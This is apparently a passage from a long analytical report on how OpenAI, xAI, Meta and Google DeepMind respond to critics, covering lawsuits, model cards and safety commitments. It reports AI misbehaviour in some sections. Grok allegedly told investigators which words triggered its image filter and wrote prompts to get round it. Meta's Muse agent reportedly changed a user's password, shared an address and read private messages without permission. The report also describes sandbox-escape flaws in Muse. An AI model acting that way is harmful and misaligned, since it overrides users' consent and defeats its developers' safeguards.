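OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss Altman, and it did so on 17 November 2023. Four of the six directors, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, removed him, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman was also a director, as was Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day.

Reputational criticism was part of the background. Toner had co-written a paper that October comparing OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude. According to press reports, Altman complained to her that the paper could harm the company, then discussed with other directors whether she should stay on the board.

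The board could not counter the threats that followed. Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI billions of dollars but had no seat on the board, offered on Monday to hire Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably fail if the company collapsed. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the letter.

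Altman had his job back by the following Tuesday night. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined.

The directors still had the legal authority to refuse to reinstate Altman, but they would probably have been left overseeing a company with hardly any staff. Altman had no shares or majority of votes, yet his employees' loyalty protected him at least as well as Class B shares would have.

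The board also handled the dismissal badly. It gave the staff almost no reasons, so it is unclear whether they would have accepted a well-explained dismissal over safety. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, had caused the dismissal, according to the company's March 2024 summary. OpenAI's directors may have more public support in a future dispute, since two states negotiated the Foundation's present powers. But the Foundation has not yet used those powers against something that most of the staff and investors want.

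The same threat could in principle work against a founder with most of the votes, because the founder still needs staff to build models. Whether it does depends on how much the founder minds losing people. OpenAI's directors gave in before anyone had left for Microsoft. Musk lost senior staff at xAI, said in March 2026 that the company was being rebuilt from its foundations, and carried on.

### Control and attitude

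A founder who controls the company can ignore critics, but whether he does depends on his attitude. Control alone did not make Meta or Anthropic unresponsive. Meta's safety score rose while Zuckerberg controlled the company, and Anthropic's co-founders, who have a majority, gave METR the right to publish bad news about them.

A controlling founder can also concede faster than other leaders, because he doesn't have to persuade anyone else. Critics who win him over may get more from him than they would from a cautious board.

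Musk has warned about AI for longer than most people in the industry. In 2014 he compared developing it to summoning a demon. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute and helped found OpenAI. In March 2023 he signed the institute's open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he incorporated xAI the same month. He has since put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–20%.

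Musk disagrees with most of xAI's critics about what would make AI safe. He has argued that the most dangerous AI would be one trained to lie for the sake of political correctness, and that an AI that cares about truth and wants to understand the universe would probably keep humans around because they are interesting. Someone who believes this could regard many content filters as part of the danger. That would explain a permissive chatbot, but not why xAI publishes little about its tests of whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, since he has no obvious reason to oppose such tests.

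### Grok 4 and the missing system card

xAI made some quick changes in 2025. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. After a day or so of embarrassing coverage, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's question. It began publishing the prompts so that outsiders could check them. In July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI deleted posts, withdrew the instructions it held responsible and apologised within four days.

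xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the Hitler posts, without a system card. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the decision to publish no safety documentation "reckless". Both worked for competitors, although researchers at rival companies rarely criticise each other's releases so openly. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Nobody outside could check the results.

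On 20 August, six weeks after releasing Grok 4, xAI published a model card for it and a revised safety framework. The card covered misuse, deception and knowledge useful for making weapons, and described filters for dangerous requests in biology and chemistry. xAI continued to publish cards for later models that year.

The researchers' criticism was the most visible pressure on xAI before it published the card. But the duties for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act began on 2 August, and xAI had just signed the safety chapter of the European code, under which developers are expected to document their risk assessments. A company preparing for those duties would have needed much of the material in the card. xAI gave no reason for the timing, so the card could be a response to either pressure or both.

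The card was also a limited concession. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute still found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including a lack of data on whether its models can do AI research.

### The sexualised images

Grok's image generation and editing tools became available to all users in December 2025, according to Virginia's later lawsuit. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that this led to a large number of realistic sexual images of real people, mostly women, made without their consent. Users could reply to someone's photograph on X and ask Grok to alter it in public. On 1 January Musk used the feature to make an image of himself in a bikini, according to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026).

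The most widely cited estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has long been in conflict with Musk. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate for children is based on roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. Judging someone's age from an image adds more uncertainty, but even half the estimate would be more than a thousand such images a day.

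xAI's first restriction stopped people who didn't pay from generating or editing images. Rankin presents it as a response to temporary bans announced by Malaysia and Indonesia and to investigations in other countries. Virginia links it to the wider public backlash. It probably cost the company little, since Virginia says that X's revenue from purchases in its mobile app rose by 18% in a single day, and that the separate Grok app and website stayed free. A restriction that may have made money hardly counts as a concession.

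On 14 January X said it had stopped the Grok account on its platform from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. xAI said it would also block users from generating such images "where it's illegal". These changes limited the product, but they gave less protection to people in countries that had not banned such images, even though the harm to them was the same.

Musk wrote that month that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, and that the company fixed any bug at once. Most of the critics were complaining about sexualised images more broadly, so his claim about nudity and their complaints could both be true.

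In early February, Reuters tested the new limits and found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when reporters told it the subjects did not consent. Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker's lawsuit* reports this finding and adds that X and xAI did not address detailed questions about it. The following month, Musk defended the tool by comparing it with R-rated films.

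### xAI's defence

Jess Asato, a Labour member of Britain's parliament who had criticised Musk and Grok, sued xAI at the High Court in London after users made sexualised images of her. One was a video of her being drugged with chloroform and prepared for a sexual assault. xAI's written defence, dated 29 October 2026, says that the company removed images that broke its terms, including the video. About the images it left up, it makes two arguments:

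- Reasonable people would see that the images were made by AI, fictitious and implausible, so they did not breach her right to privacy.
- xAI did not breach her data protection rights, partly because users, not xAI, decided what the prompts said.

Asato replied that the company admits rewriting users' requests to add its own graphic details and publishing the results from an account it controls. That seems to seriously weaken the argument about prompts, if the court accepts her description. The privacy argument is more plausible as law than as an answer to critics, because their complaint was not mainly that viewers mistook the pictures for photographs, and a person can be humiliated by an image that everyone knows is fake.

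In July xAI had sued a man in the United States, alleging that he used Grok to create child sexual abuse material. The lawsuit fits the same position that people who misuse the tool are to blame.

Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. No court has ruled on their allegations. Virginia claims that Musk personally pressed staff to loosen the limits on Grok's image tool because xAI was behind its rivals, and that xAI's safety team had only two or three people before the tool launched. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) quotes Virginia's view that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". If Virginia is right, Musk went further than ignoring critics, because he chose the weak safeguards they objected to.

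Some of the states' evidence is ambiguous. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, writes that the two companies' reports of suspected child exploitation to a national clearing house rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. Oregon treats the increase as a sign of weak safeguards, but a company would also report more if it began looking harder. The stronger evidence is that fewer than one in ten of xAI's more than 135,000 earlier reports were usable at first, because they lacked information investigators needed.

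xAI's statement said that "protecting children is non-negotiable" and that sexual images of minors and explicit images of real people without consent have no place in Grok. It blamed people who deliberately broke its terms and worked to get round its safeguards. The company said it had acted promptly to tighten them, and that it now screens every prompt before making an image and checks every image afterwards. Virginia's investigators say that shortly before the suit they could still turn ordinary photographs into sexualised images. When Grok blocked a request, they say, it told them which words had triggered the filter and wrote prompts that worked. Filters can improve a great deal and still fail such a test, but a chatbot that helps users evade its own filter is hard to square with careful checking.

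Beforehand, the companies' representatives met Virginia officials and declined to sign an assurance of voluntary compliance, a settlement in which a business avoids a trial by promising to follow the law. Refusing can be sensible for a company that thinks it has done nothing wrong, and it leaves the decision to a judge.

New Mexico sued Elon Musk and his companies on 1 December. According to Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026), whose headline omits "New", the state alleges that the companies ignored repeated warnings from employees, testers and users. Musk's votes protect him from shareholders but not from a state's lawsuit.

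The penalties could be large even for SpaceX. Virginia wants up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and says devices in the state downloaded the Grok app 986,624 times. If a court counted each download as a violation, though it may well not, the penalty could reach about $2.5 billion, or 3% of the $75 billion SpaceX planned to raise by listing its shares.

### What came before each change

| Date | What xAI did | What came before |
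|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Published Grok's system prompts | Press coverage of the "white genocide" answers |
| July 2025 | Apologised and withdrew instructions | Press coverage of the Hitler posts |
| August 2025 | Published a Grok 4 card and a revised framework | Researchers' criticism, and new duties under EU law |
| Early January 2026 | Limited image tools to paying users | Public outcry, investigations and bans abroad |
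| 14 January 2026 | Limited edits of real people | The same, with investigations growing |
| October 2026 | Denied liability and said it had removed some images | Asato's lawsuit |
| November 2026 | Defended its safeguards | Lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon |

xAI acted within days when Grok's own output embarrassed it in public, and took six weeks over a complaint about missing paperwork. King's boycott research, which found that press coverage moves companies, would lead one to expect that. The two fastest changes also came with no regulator visibly forcing them, so it would be wrong to say that xAI responds only to legal threats. Its lawsuits have so far produced denials, but defendants seldom concede in their first reply, and the state cases are only weeks old.

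xAI had published Grok's prompts to answer other critics, but Virginia later quoted them as evidence in its complaint. The prompts told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. xAI's lawyers might reasonably want to disclose less next time.

### Musk's support for Amodei's appeal

In September 2026 Musk endorsed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, posting "Dario is right". He may well have meant it, since the post is consistent with what he has said since 2014 and with his support for California's SB 1047, which would have let the state sue xAI over a catastrophe. Wanting everyone to slow down is also compatible with racing until they do, and Musk has said he would rather take part in building AI than watch others do it.

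A coordinated slowdown needs other companies and governments, so Musk can't be blamed for not delivering one by himself. But xAI could do several things that critics ask for without anyone else's agreement, such as hiring more safety staff or writing a rule to hold back any model that crosses a dangerous threshold. It could also have answered the survey that the Future of Life Institute sent it in April, which would have taken a few days' work at most. xAI had answered all three earlier surveys while Musk was in charge.

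Musk's control alone therefore can't explain the missing reply. By then, besides the sale to SpaceX and the staff departures, xAI faced questions about Grok from investigators in several countries, which could have made a voluntary questionnaire a low priority. Devin Kim, a former engineer, says in his lawsuit that xAI dismissed him for raising safety concerns. If he is right, staff may also have had little reason to volunteer to answer the questionnaire.

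## Did past scandals teach Meta and X to sit out criticism?

Zuckerberg and Musk had each run a social network through public scandals before critics turned to their AI. According to the inoculation hypothesis, a company that has survived repeated scandals without lasting loss learns that criticism passes, so it stops responding to it. Its critics also already expect it to behave badly, so a new scandal changes few minds.

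A damaging story can do less harm to the reputation of a developer that people already distrust. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that one developer is careless and a 90% chance that another is. A story then comes out about each, of a kind three times as likely to appear about a careless developer as about a careful one. By Bayes' rule, the 10% rises to 25%, but the 90% rises only to about 96%.

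But a company with a bad reputation also has more to gain from good news. If people think there is a 90% chance that a developer is careless, a story that is three times as likely to appear when a developer is careful lowers that to 75%, a bigger change than the scandal caused. So low expectations are a reason to ignore critics only if people wouldn't believe an improvement either. King's boycott research also found that press attention influenced companies more when their reputation had recently fallen, so the first few scandals should make a company easier to influence.

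### Facebook's scandals in figures

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, is the usual example of a company that withstood public criticism. In March 2018 newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped buying Facebook advertisements over hate speech on the site. In the autumn of 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal documents, including research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies.

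| Event | Share price before | Low within two months | Back at the earlier price | Revenue in the year before, the year itself and the year after | Monthly Facebook users, the December before and the December after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | $185 | $152 | May 2018 | $40.7bn, $55.8bn, $70.7bn | 2.13bn, 2.32bn |
| Advertiser boycott, 2020 | $236 | $216 | July 2020 | $70.7bn, $86.0bn, $117.9bn | 2.50bn, 2.80bn |
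| Haugen disclosures, 2021 | $379 | $312 | January 2024 | $86.0bn, $117.9bn, $116.6bn | 2.80bn, 2.91bn |

The revenue and user figures come from the company's annual reports, and the share prices are daily closing prices.

The damage from Cambridge Analytica lasted longer than the table suggests. Facebook's shares fell 19% in a day in July 2018 after the company forecast slower growth and heavier spending, partly on security, and they ended the year at about $131. Facebook's daily users in Europe fell by about 1%. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and the shares rose when news of the fine came out.

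The 2020 boycott did less harm. Facebook's 100 biggest advertisers brought in only 16% of its revenue that spring, and revenue from July to September was 22% higher than a year earlier. Facebook made some changes, such as labelling politicians' posts that broke its rules. But Zuckerberg told staff that the advertisers would be back "soon enough", according to The Information, and many of them were.

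The Haugen disclosures are harder to judge, because the shares took more than two years to recover. The steepest drop came in February 2022, when Meta reported its first fall in daily users and warned that Apple's new iPhone privacy rules would cost it about $10 billion that year. Investors also disliked its spending on virtual reality, and Haugen's documents may have played some part. The shares rose from about $93 in late 2022 to $773 in July 2025, according to Mint's *Meta shares jump 4% as Facebook parent settles major teen addiction lawsuit* (2026), although few of her supporters thought Meta had fixed the problems she described.

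So Zuckerberg had decent evidence by 2025 that criticism passes. His voting control also meant that none of these scandals threatened his job.

Meta's largest bill came on 26 August 2026, when it agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle claims by most American states that it had designed its platforms to addict children and had misled people about their safety. Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026) reports that $459 million of this was for privacy claims over Cambridge Analytica, eight years after the scandal. The full amount is about $1.8 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta's shares closed about 1% higher on the day of the agreement.

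Meta also accepted binding rules for teenagers, including a two-hour daily limit and a curfew from midnight to 6am. Mishcon de Reya's *Meta's $18 billion settlement* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the trial was barely a week old, Zuckerberg was on the witness list, and internal research on harm to children was entering the public record. Jim Speta, a law professor quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18bn to settle claims* (2026), says Meta settled because it had already lost cases in Los Angeles and New Mexico and because public opinion had turned against social media companies. If he is right, the criticism that Meta had withstood for years eventually contributed to the settlement, but only once there was a court case.

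### Zuckerberg's "20 year mistake"

In September 2024 Zuckerberg told a podcast audience that he was done apologising. Platformer's *Mark Zuckerberg's 20-year mistake* quotes him saying that Facebook had got many things wrong and needed to fix them. But he regretted accepting blame for problems he didn't think the company had caused, because some critics treated each admission as a reason to "kick you for more stuff". He said Facebook should have been clearer about what it was responsible for and should push back harder on unfounded allegations.

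Meta's experience fits Baron and Diermeier's model, in which an early concession becomes the starting point for the next demand, better than it fits the inoculation hypothesis. Zuckerberg called the political misjudgement a "20 year mistake" and thought the company's brand would need about another ten years to recover. He expected the damage to last two decades, so he doesn't believe that criticism passes, but he seems to have learned that apologising doesn't make the damage end sooner.

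The order of events gives the hypothesis some support. After 2016 Facebook apologised repeatedly, hired large numbers of content moderators and gave $280 million to the Oversight Board, a body that reviews its decisions about users' posts. So the early scandals made the company more responsive for several years, and it became less responsive only later. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, but it may have been responding to a new audience, since President Trump, who had often attacked the company, took office two weeks later.

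Platformer's explanation is that apologizing had gained Zuckerberg very little. Congress had passed no national law regulating the company, and its user numbers and share price were near record highs, but most people still didn't trust it with their data. This is the case in the Bayesian example where people don't believe the good news.

### The advertisers who left X

Musk didn't learn at X that criticism costs a company little, because it was expensive there. Twitter took in $4.5 billion from advertising in 2021, the last full year before he bought it and renamed it X. Bloomberg reported that X expected about $2.5 billion for 2023. X no longer had a public share price, but by the end of November 2023 the fund manager Fidelity valued its stake at roughly 70% less than it had paid. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that daily US use of X's app fell 23% between November 2022 and February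 2024, though X disputed that it was shrinking.

Most of X's advertising losses came before the best-known dispute, in November 2023. Many advertisers left soon after Musk took over in October 2022 and cut moderation staff. In the later dispute, Musk endorsed an antisemitic post, and the campaign group Media Matters reported that X had placed big brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi material. IBM, Apple, Disney and others then stopped advertising on X.

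Musk expressed regret for the post but told the departing advertisers, with an obscenity, that he didn't want them back. In the same interview he said the boycott might kill the company. X sued Media Matters, and the following year it sued an association of advertisers and several of its members.

Musk's response looks more like defiance than learned indifference. An owner who expects trouble to pass has no reason to sue, and wouldn't tell an audience that his company might not survive. In the invented example at the start, a leader would pay $3 million not to be seen giving in. Musk accepted losses hundreds of times larger. He may have privately expected the advertisers to return and enjoyed the drama, but enjoying the drama wouldn't be something he learned from experience either.

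Some large advertisers returned to X after the 2024 election, when Musk was close to the incoming president. In March 2025 xAI bought X for $33 billion after debts, a price set between two companies that Musk controlled. He may well have concluded that defiance works in the end, but he could have learned that only after defying his critics. He also responds to some embarrassment, since xAI apologised within days when Grok praised Hitler.

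### Meta's chatbot rules for children

Meta's leaders dismissed warnings about AI catastrophe for years. In 2017 Zuckerberg called people who talked up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." Past scandals can't explain this attitude, because Zuckerberg made his remark before Cambridge Analytica. LeCun also had a technical reason, which was that he thought today's language models were nowhere near human intelligence.

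Complaints about current harm to children are closer to Meta's earlier scandals. On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document about what Meta's chatbots could say. According to *US senators call for Meta probe after Reuters report on its AI policies* (Godoy, 2025), the rules permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One example allowed a chatbot to tell a shirtless eight-year-old that every inch of him was a masterpiece.

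Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. Reuters had reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the rules, which makes a simple error hard to believe. Questions from Reuters led Meta to make its first change, removing the passages before the story came out and before senators reacted angrily. Senator Josh Hawley complained that Meta had acted only once it "got CAUGHT", and called for an investigation.

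The later changes did follow political pressure. Semafor reported that a bipartisan group of senators wrote to Zuckerberg asking him to bar advertising targeted at minors and to add a system for referring children to mental health services. In October Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off their children's chats with its AI characters or block particular characters, and would get a summary of the topics discussed but not the full chats (Fortune, 2025). On 23 January 2026 it said that it would stop teenagers from using the characters until a new version was ready. *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (Associated Press, 2026) noted that this came a week before Meta was due in court over harm to children.

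Meta lost nothing by removing some indefensible sentences, and did so in less than two weeks. It took five months to cut teenagers off from a product, and acted just before a trial. This is roughly what one would expect under the concession rule from a company that weighs its losses. A company that had decided to sit out criticism would have done neither. A New Mexico judge has since ordered Meta to restrict its AI chatbots, so part of the change there is no longer voluntary.

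### The gag order on a former employee

Sarah Wynn-Williams was Facebook's director of global public policy until the company dismissed her in 2017. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses Zuckerberg and other executives of cruelty and of courting Chinese officials. Within days Meta persuaded an arbitrator that she had probably broken the non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement. The arbitrator's interim order forbids her to promote the book or to disparage Meta, even in remarks she believes are true, according to The Washington Times (2025).

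She sued in June 2026 to have the order lifted. In *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*, Ortutay (2026) reports her allegations that Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach and has sent people to photograph her at public events. She also says Meta objected when she sat silently on a panel at a literary festival, because the other panellists were critics of the company.

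Meta says that Wynn-Williams took a large payment in return for her promise, that an arbitrator has ruled against her, and that the book is "riddled with false claims". Eslinger (2026), in *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, puts the payment at $780,000. At $50,000 per breach, 16 breaches would cost her more than she received. Meta has a fair contractual case, but so did OpenAI in 2024, when it released most of its former staff from similar promises after a week of bad publicity. Wynn-Williams was still under the order in late November 2026, when she wrote in *The Guardian* that she had begun to censor herself without meaning to (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*).

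Meta wouldn't spend this much effort on one author if it thought criticism was harmless. It has particular reason to fear former employees. Haugen was one, and so was Arturo Béjar, who testified in the states' trial that safety was not a meaningful priority at the company. Enforcing the agreement may deter others who have documents or memories to share. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable marks for quality but said that enforcement of the agreement and "other suppression of dissent" undermined it. Meta may have learned from its scandals to keep insiders quiet.

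### Whether Meta really delayed Muse for safety

The best evidence against the inoculation hypothesis is Meta's behavior in 2026, when it published a fuller safety framework, answered the AI Safety Index survey for the first time and rose from sixth place to fourth in its ranking. The index's reviewers credited Meta with giving more detail on how it identifies risks and paying outsiders to report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. If Zuckerberg did delay Muse for safety, as he claims, that would also count against the hypothesis.

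Muse is an AI agent that acts for its users in their email, calendars and shopping accounts. It runs on Muse Spark, a model Meta released in April. Meta does seem to have delayed Muse's release. The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* reports that Meta had a version it could have released by the spring and spent months on safety features. In tests with employees, the agent had sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites.

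Meta's reported reason for ending the delay is less flattering. In August an agent made by Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees, was becoming popular. Three people with knowledge of a meeting that month said that Zuckerberg feared losing ground and declared Muse ready despite the risks. His two senior AI executives, Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman, knew of safety problems in recent tests, including one in which Muse changed a user's password without permission. Meta released it on 8 September. A spokesperson denied that Instinct had influenced the decision.

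Meta was still fixing serious security flaws in the last two weeks before the launch. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to keep it apart from other users' data and Meta's own systems. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports that engineers found several ways out, at least one of which could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive company databases. The work to close them began on 27 August and took several teams a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it must have continued after the launch. An anonymous Meta source described "half-baked protections being rushed out". Koebler adds that a last-minute push isn't unusual before a big launch, and that at least one of the flaws was related to an exploit in the underlying Linux software that came to light only in July.

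Since its launch, Muse has given a user's address to a seller without permission, and has read a user's private messages and brought them up in conversation. These are small failures for a product with 1.8 million daily users. Meta also offers $300,000 to any researcher who can break out of the virtual machine.

Zuckerberg's claim is therefore partly right. Meta voluntarily delayed its launch by several months in a market where being first mattered a lot. But it launched before the problems were fixed, and the launch date appears to have depended on a competitor.

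### Liability and trust

In his reply to Amodei, Zuckerberg argued that liability and users' trust would keep companies careful. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he also said that a balance of power between developers keeps AI safe, and agreed with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that market pressure would hold companies to account.

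Meta's history is a good test of the argument about liability. The states valued their case at $193 billion, and Meta settled for at most $18 billion, about 9% of that. If a company expects to pay 9 cents for every dollar of harm, it has a financial reason to spend up to 9 cents preventing that dollar of harm. The states never proved their figure, so the true ratio could be a lot higher. Still, the money came years after much of the alleged harm. Liability did get teenagers a curfew and a time limit that voluntary promises hadn't, but it would be of little use after a catastrophe.

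The need to keep users' trust probably constrains developers of AI agents more than it constrained social networks, though users can only punish mistakes they notice. People kept using Facebook while telling pollsters that they didn't trust it, partly because their friends were there. Users have to trust an agent with much more if it can read their email and spend their money, and they can switch to OpenAI's agent without persuading their friends to move.

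### What explains Meta's change in 2026

New leadership could have made Meta more responsive to criticism. Zuckerberg reorganised the company's AI work around Wang and Friedman in mid-2025, and LeCun, the most outspoken sceptic of catastrophic risk, left later that year. But Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Meta was still sixth in the index that December and was the only American company not to answer the survey. The new executives may have needed time, but according to the account of the August meeting, Zuckerberg overrode whatever worries they had.

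The law is a more plausible explanation for Meta's framework, because several of the framework's commitments closely follow California's SB 53. It is also consistent with Meta tightening its limits on chatbots for teenagers a week before a trial. But Meta refused to sign the European code, so it wasn't trying to please every regulator.

No law required Meta to delay Muse, and the best explanation for the delay is that Meta wanted to sell agents. It committed to building one after OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, became popular with software developers. Zuckerberg has since described the delay in commercial terms. According to Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*, he said that he wanted Muse to be "a better product for people" and that waiting was right for Meta too. The survey answer needs little explanation, since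 by 2026 Meta had written down most of the information for regulators.

None of these explanations depends on a change in how sensitive Meta is to its critics. They suggest that Meta will keep improving the documents the law requires and fixing failures that would put people off using an agent. The commercial motive is less dependable than a rule, because wanting to sell agents gave Meta a reason to hold Muse back in the spring and a reason to release it once Instinct took off.

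## Why is Google DeepMind a middle case?

Google DeepMind, like Meta, tends to respond to critics by publishing documents, often late. But its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, shares many of the critics' fears. Semafor reported that in July 2026 he called for an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch, and for a coordinated slowdown if major risks emerged. Sixteen months earlier, Google DeepMind had released its best model without publishing anything about its safety tests.

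### The missing Gemini 2.5 Pro card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, claiming it beat rival models on standard tests "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card. When *Fortune* asked about this on 2 April, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no report, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google had promised such reports at the White House in 2023, under a G7 code of conduct that October, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

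Google's explanation was that the release was "experimental". Its head of product for Gemini said that the company releases such versions in a limited way to collect feedback, and publishes a card when a model is ready for full production. But Google had just given this version to all its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions, according to TIME. Google DeepMind also undermined the distinction when it revised the card in May. It renamed the version it had been calling "Preview" as "Experimental (03-25)", which meant that the April card had described the same model the public had been using since March.

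Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the release. It had six pages (TIME counted eight), with little detail on safety tests and no mention of outside testers. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". He suspected that Google hadn't finished its testing before the release, or that it now held back results until a model reached all users. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller report "once per model family" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

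On 28 April Google added 17 pages of results, which described significant but not yet dangerous gains in areas such as hacking. Google now mentioned "third-party external testers" but didn't name them. A longer technical report in June didn't name them either, according to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* by PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a moratorium on the most advanced AI.

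### The lawmakers' letter

PauseAI called a protest outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters for 30 June, asking only that Google publish timely reports of its safety tests. On 29 August it released PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), whose 63 signatories came from the British parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" and asked it to:

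1. treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
2. publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models;
3. name the government agencies and outside testers involved with each model, and say when they did their tests.

The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and it is debatable how many Google had broken. Companies agreed to assess risks before deployment, which Google said it had done, and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which gave them a lot of discretion. But they also agreed to explain how governments took part in testing, if at all. Google hadn't answered when reporters asked whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model, so the complaint was strongest on that point.

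Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that the institute and others had tested Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). It also gave TIME the names of three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, which immediately met part of the critics' third demand. But Google admitted that the institute had received the model only after its release, which was worse than anything in the letter. Neither reply, as reported, offered a timetable or accepted the signatories' definition of deployment.

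### What Google published with later models

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the date of each card's latest version. Updates can only make that date later, so if it matches the model's release date, the card was public by that day.

| Model | Release | Card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 (first version) | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | None |
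| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | None |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, to selected security specialists | 13 October 2026 | 13 days |

The timing had improved by 1 August 2025, four weeks before the lawmakers' letter, so the letter can't have caused it. The criticism that spring may have, and so may the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which began on 2 August. The improvement had lasted for more than a year when Google announced Argon.

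Whether Argon's card was late depends on what counts as a release. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google first gave the model to vetted security specialists because of its hacking ability, and said that paying customers would get it soon. The card covers use in the Gemini app and other Google products, so Google probably timed it for the wider launch. By the lawmakers' definition, the 13-day gap wasn't a breach, because the public couldn't yet use the model. But Google had said that the specialists and its own staff would get a version without the usual limits on hacking, and outsiders had no full account of its risks while that version was going out.

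The documents also got longer. Google published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro's dangerous capabilities, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says it contains more essential information than earlier cards. In July 2026 the dangerous capabilities report was still the only full report listed on Google DeepMind's safety page, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had come out in February. That is consistent with Google's promise of one report per model family, but Bankston had warned in 2025 that variants of a model can behave quite differently from the original.

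Google released Argon with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the length but often couldn't tell what the results meant. He also complained that Google compared Argon with whichever earlier model made it look better.

Google has been slower to name its testers. Mowshowitz criticised it for leaving them out when it released Gemini 3. On 11 December, 23 days after the release, Google DeepMind (2025) mentioned the same three organisations as before in a post about its expanded partnership with the UK AI Security Institute. Google also still makes an exception for "experimental" models. Its list has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote explains that Google released the model only as an experimental one.

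### From Project Maven to classified networks

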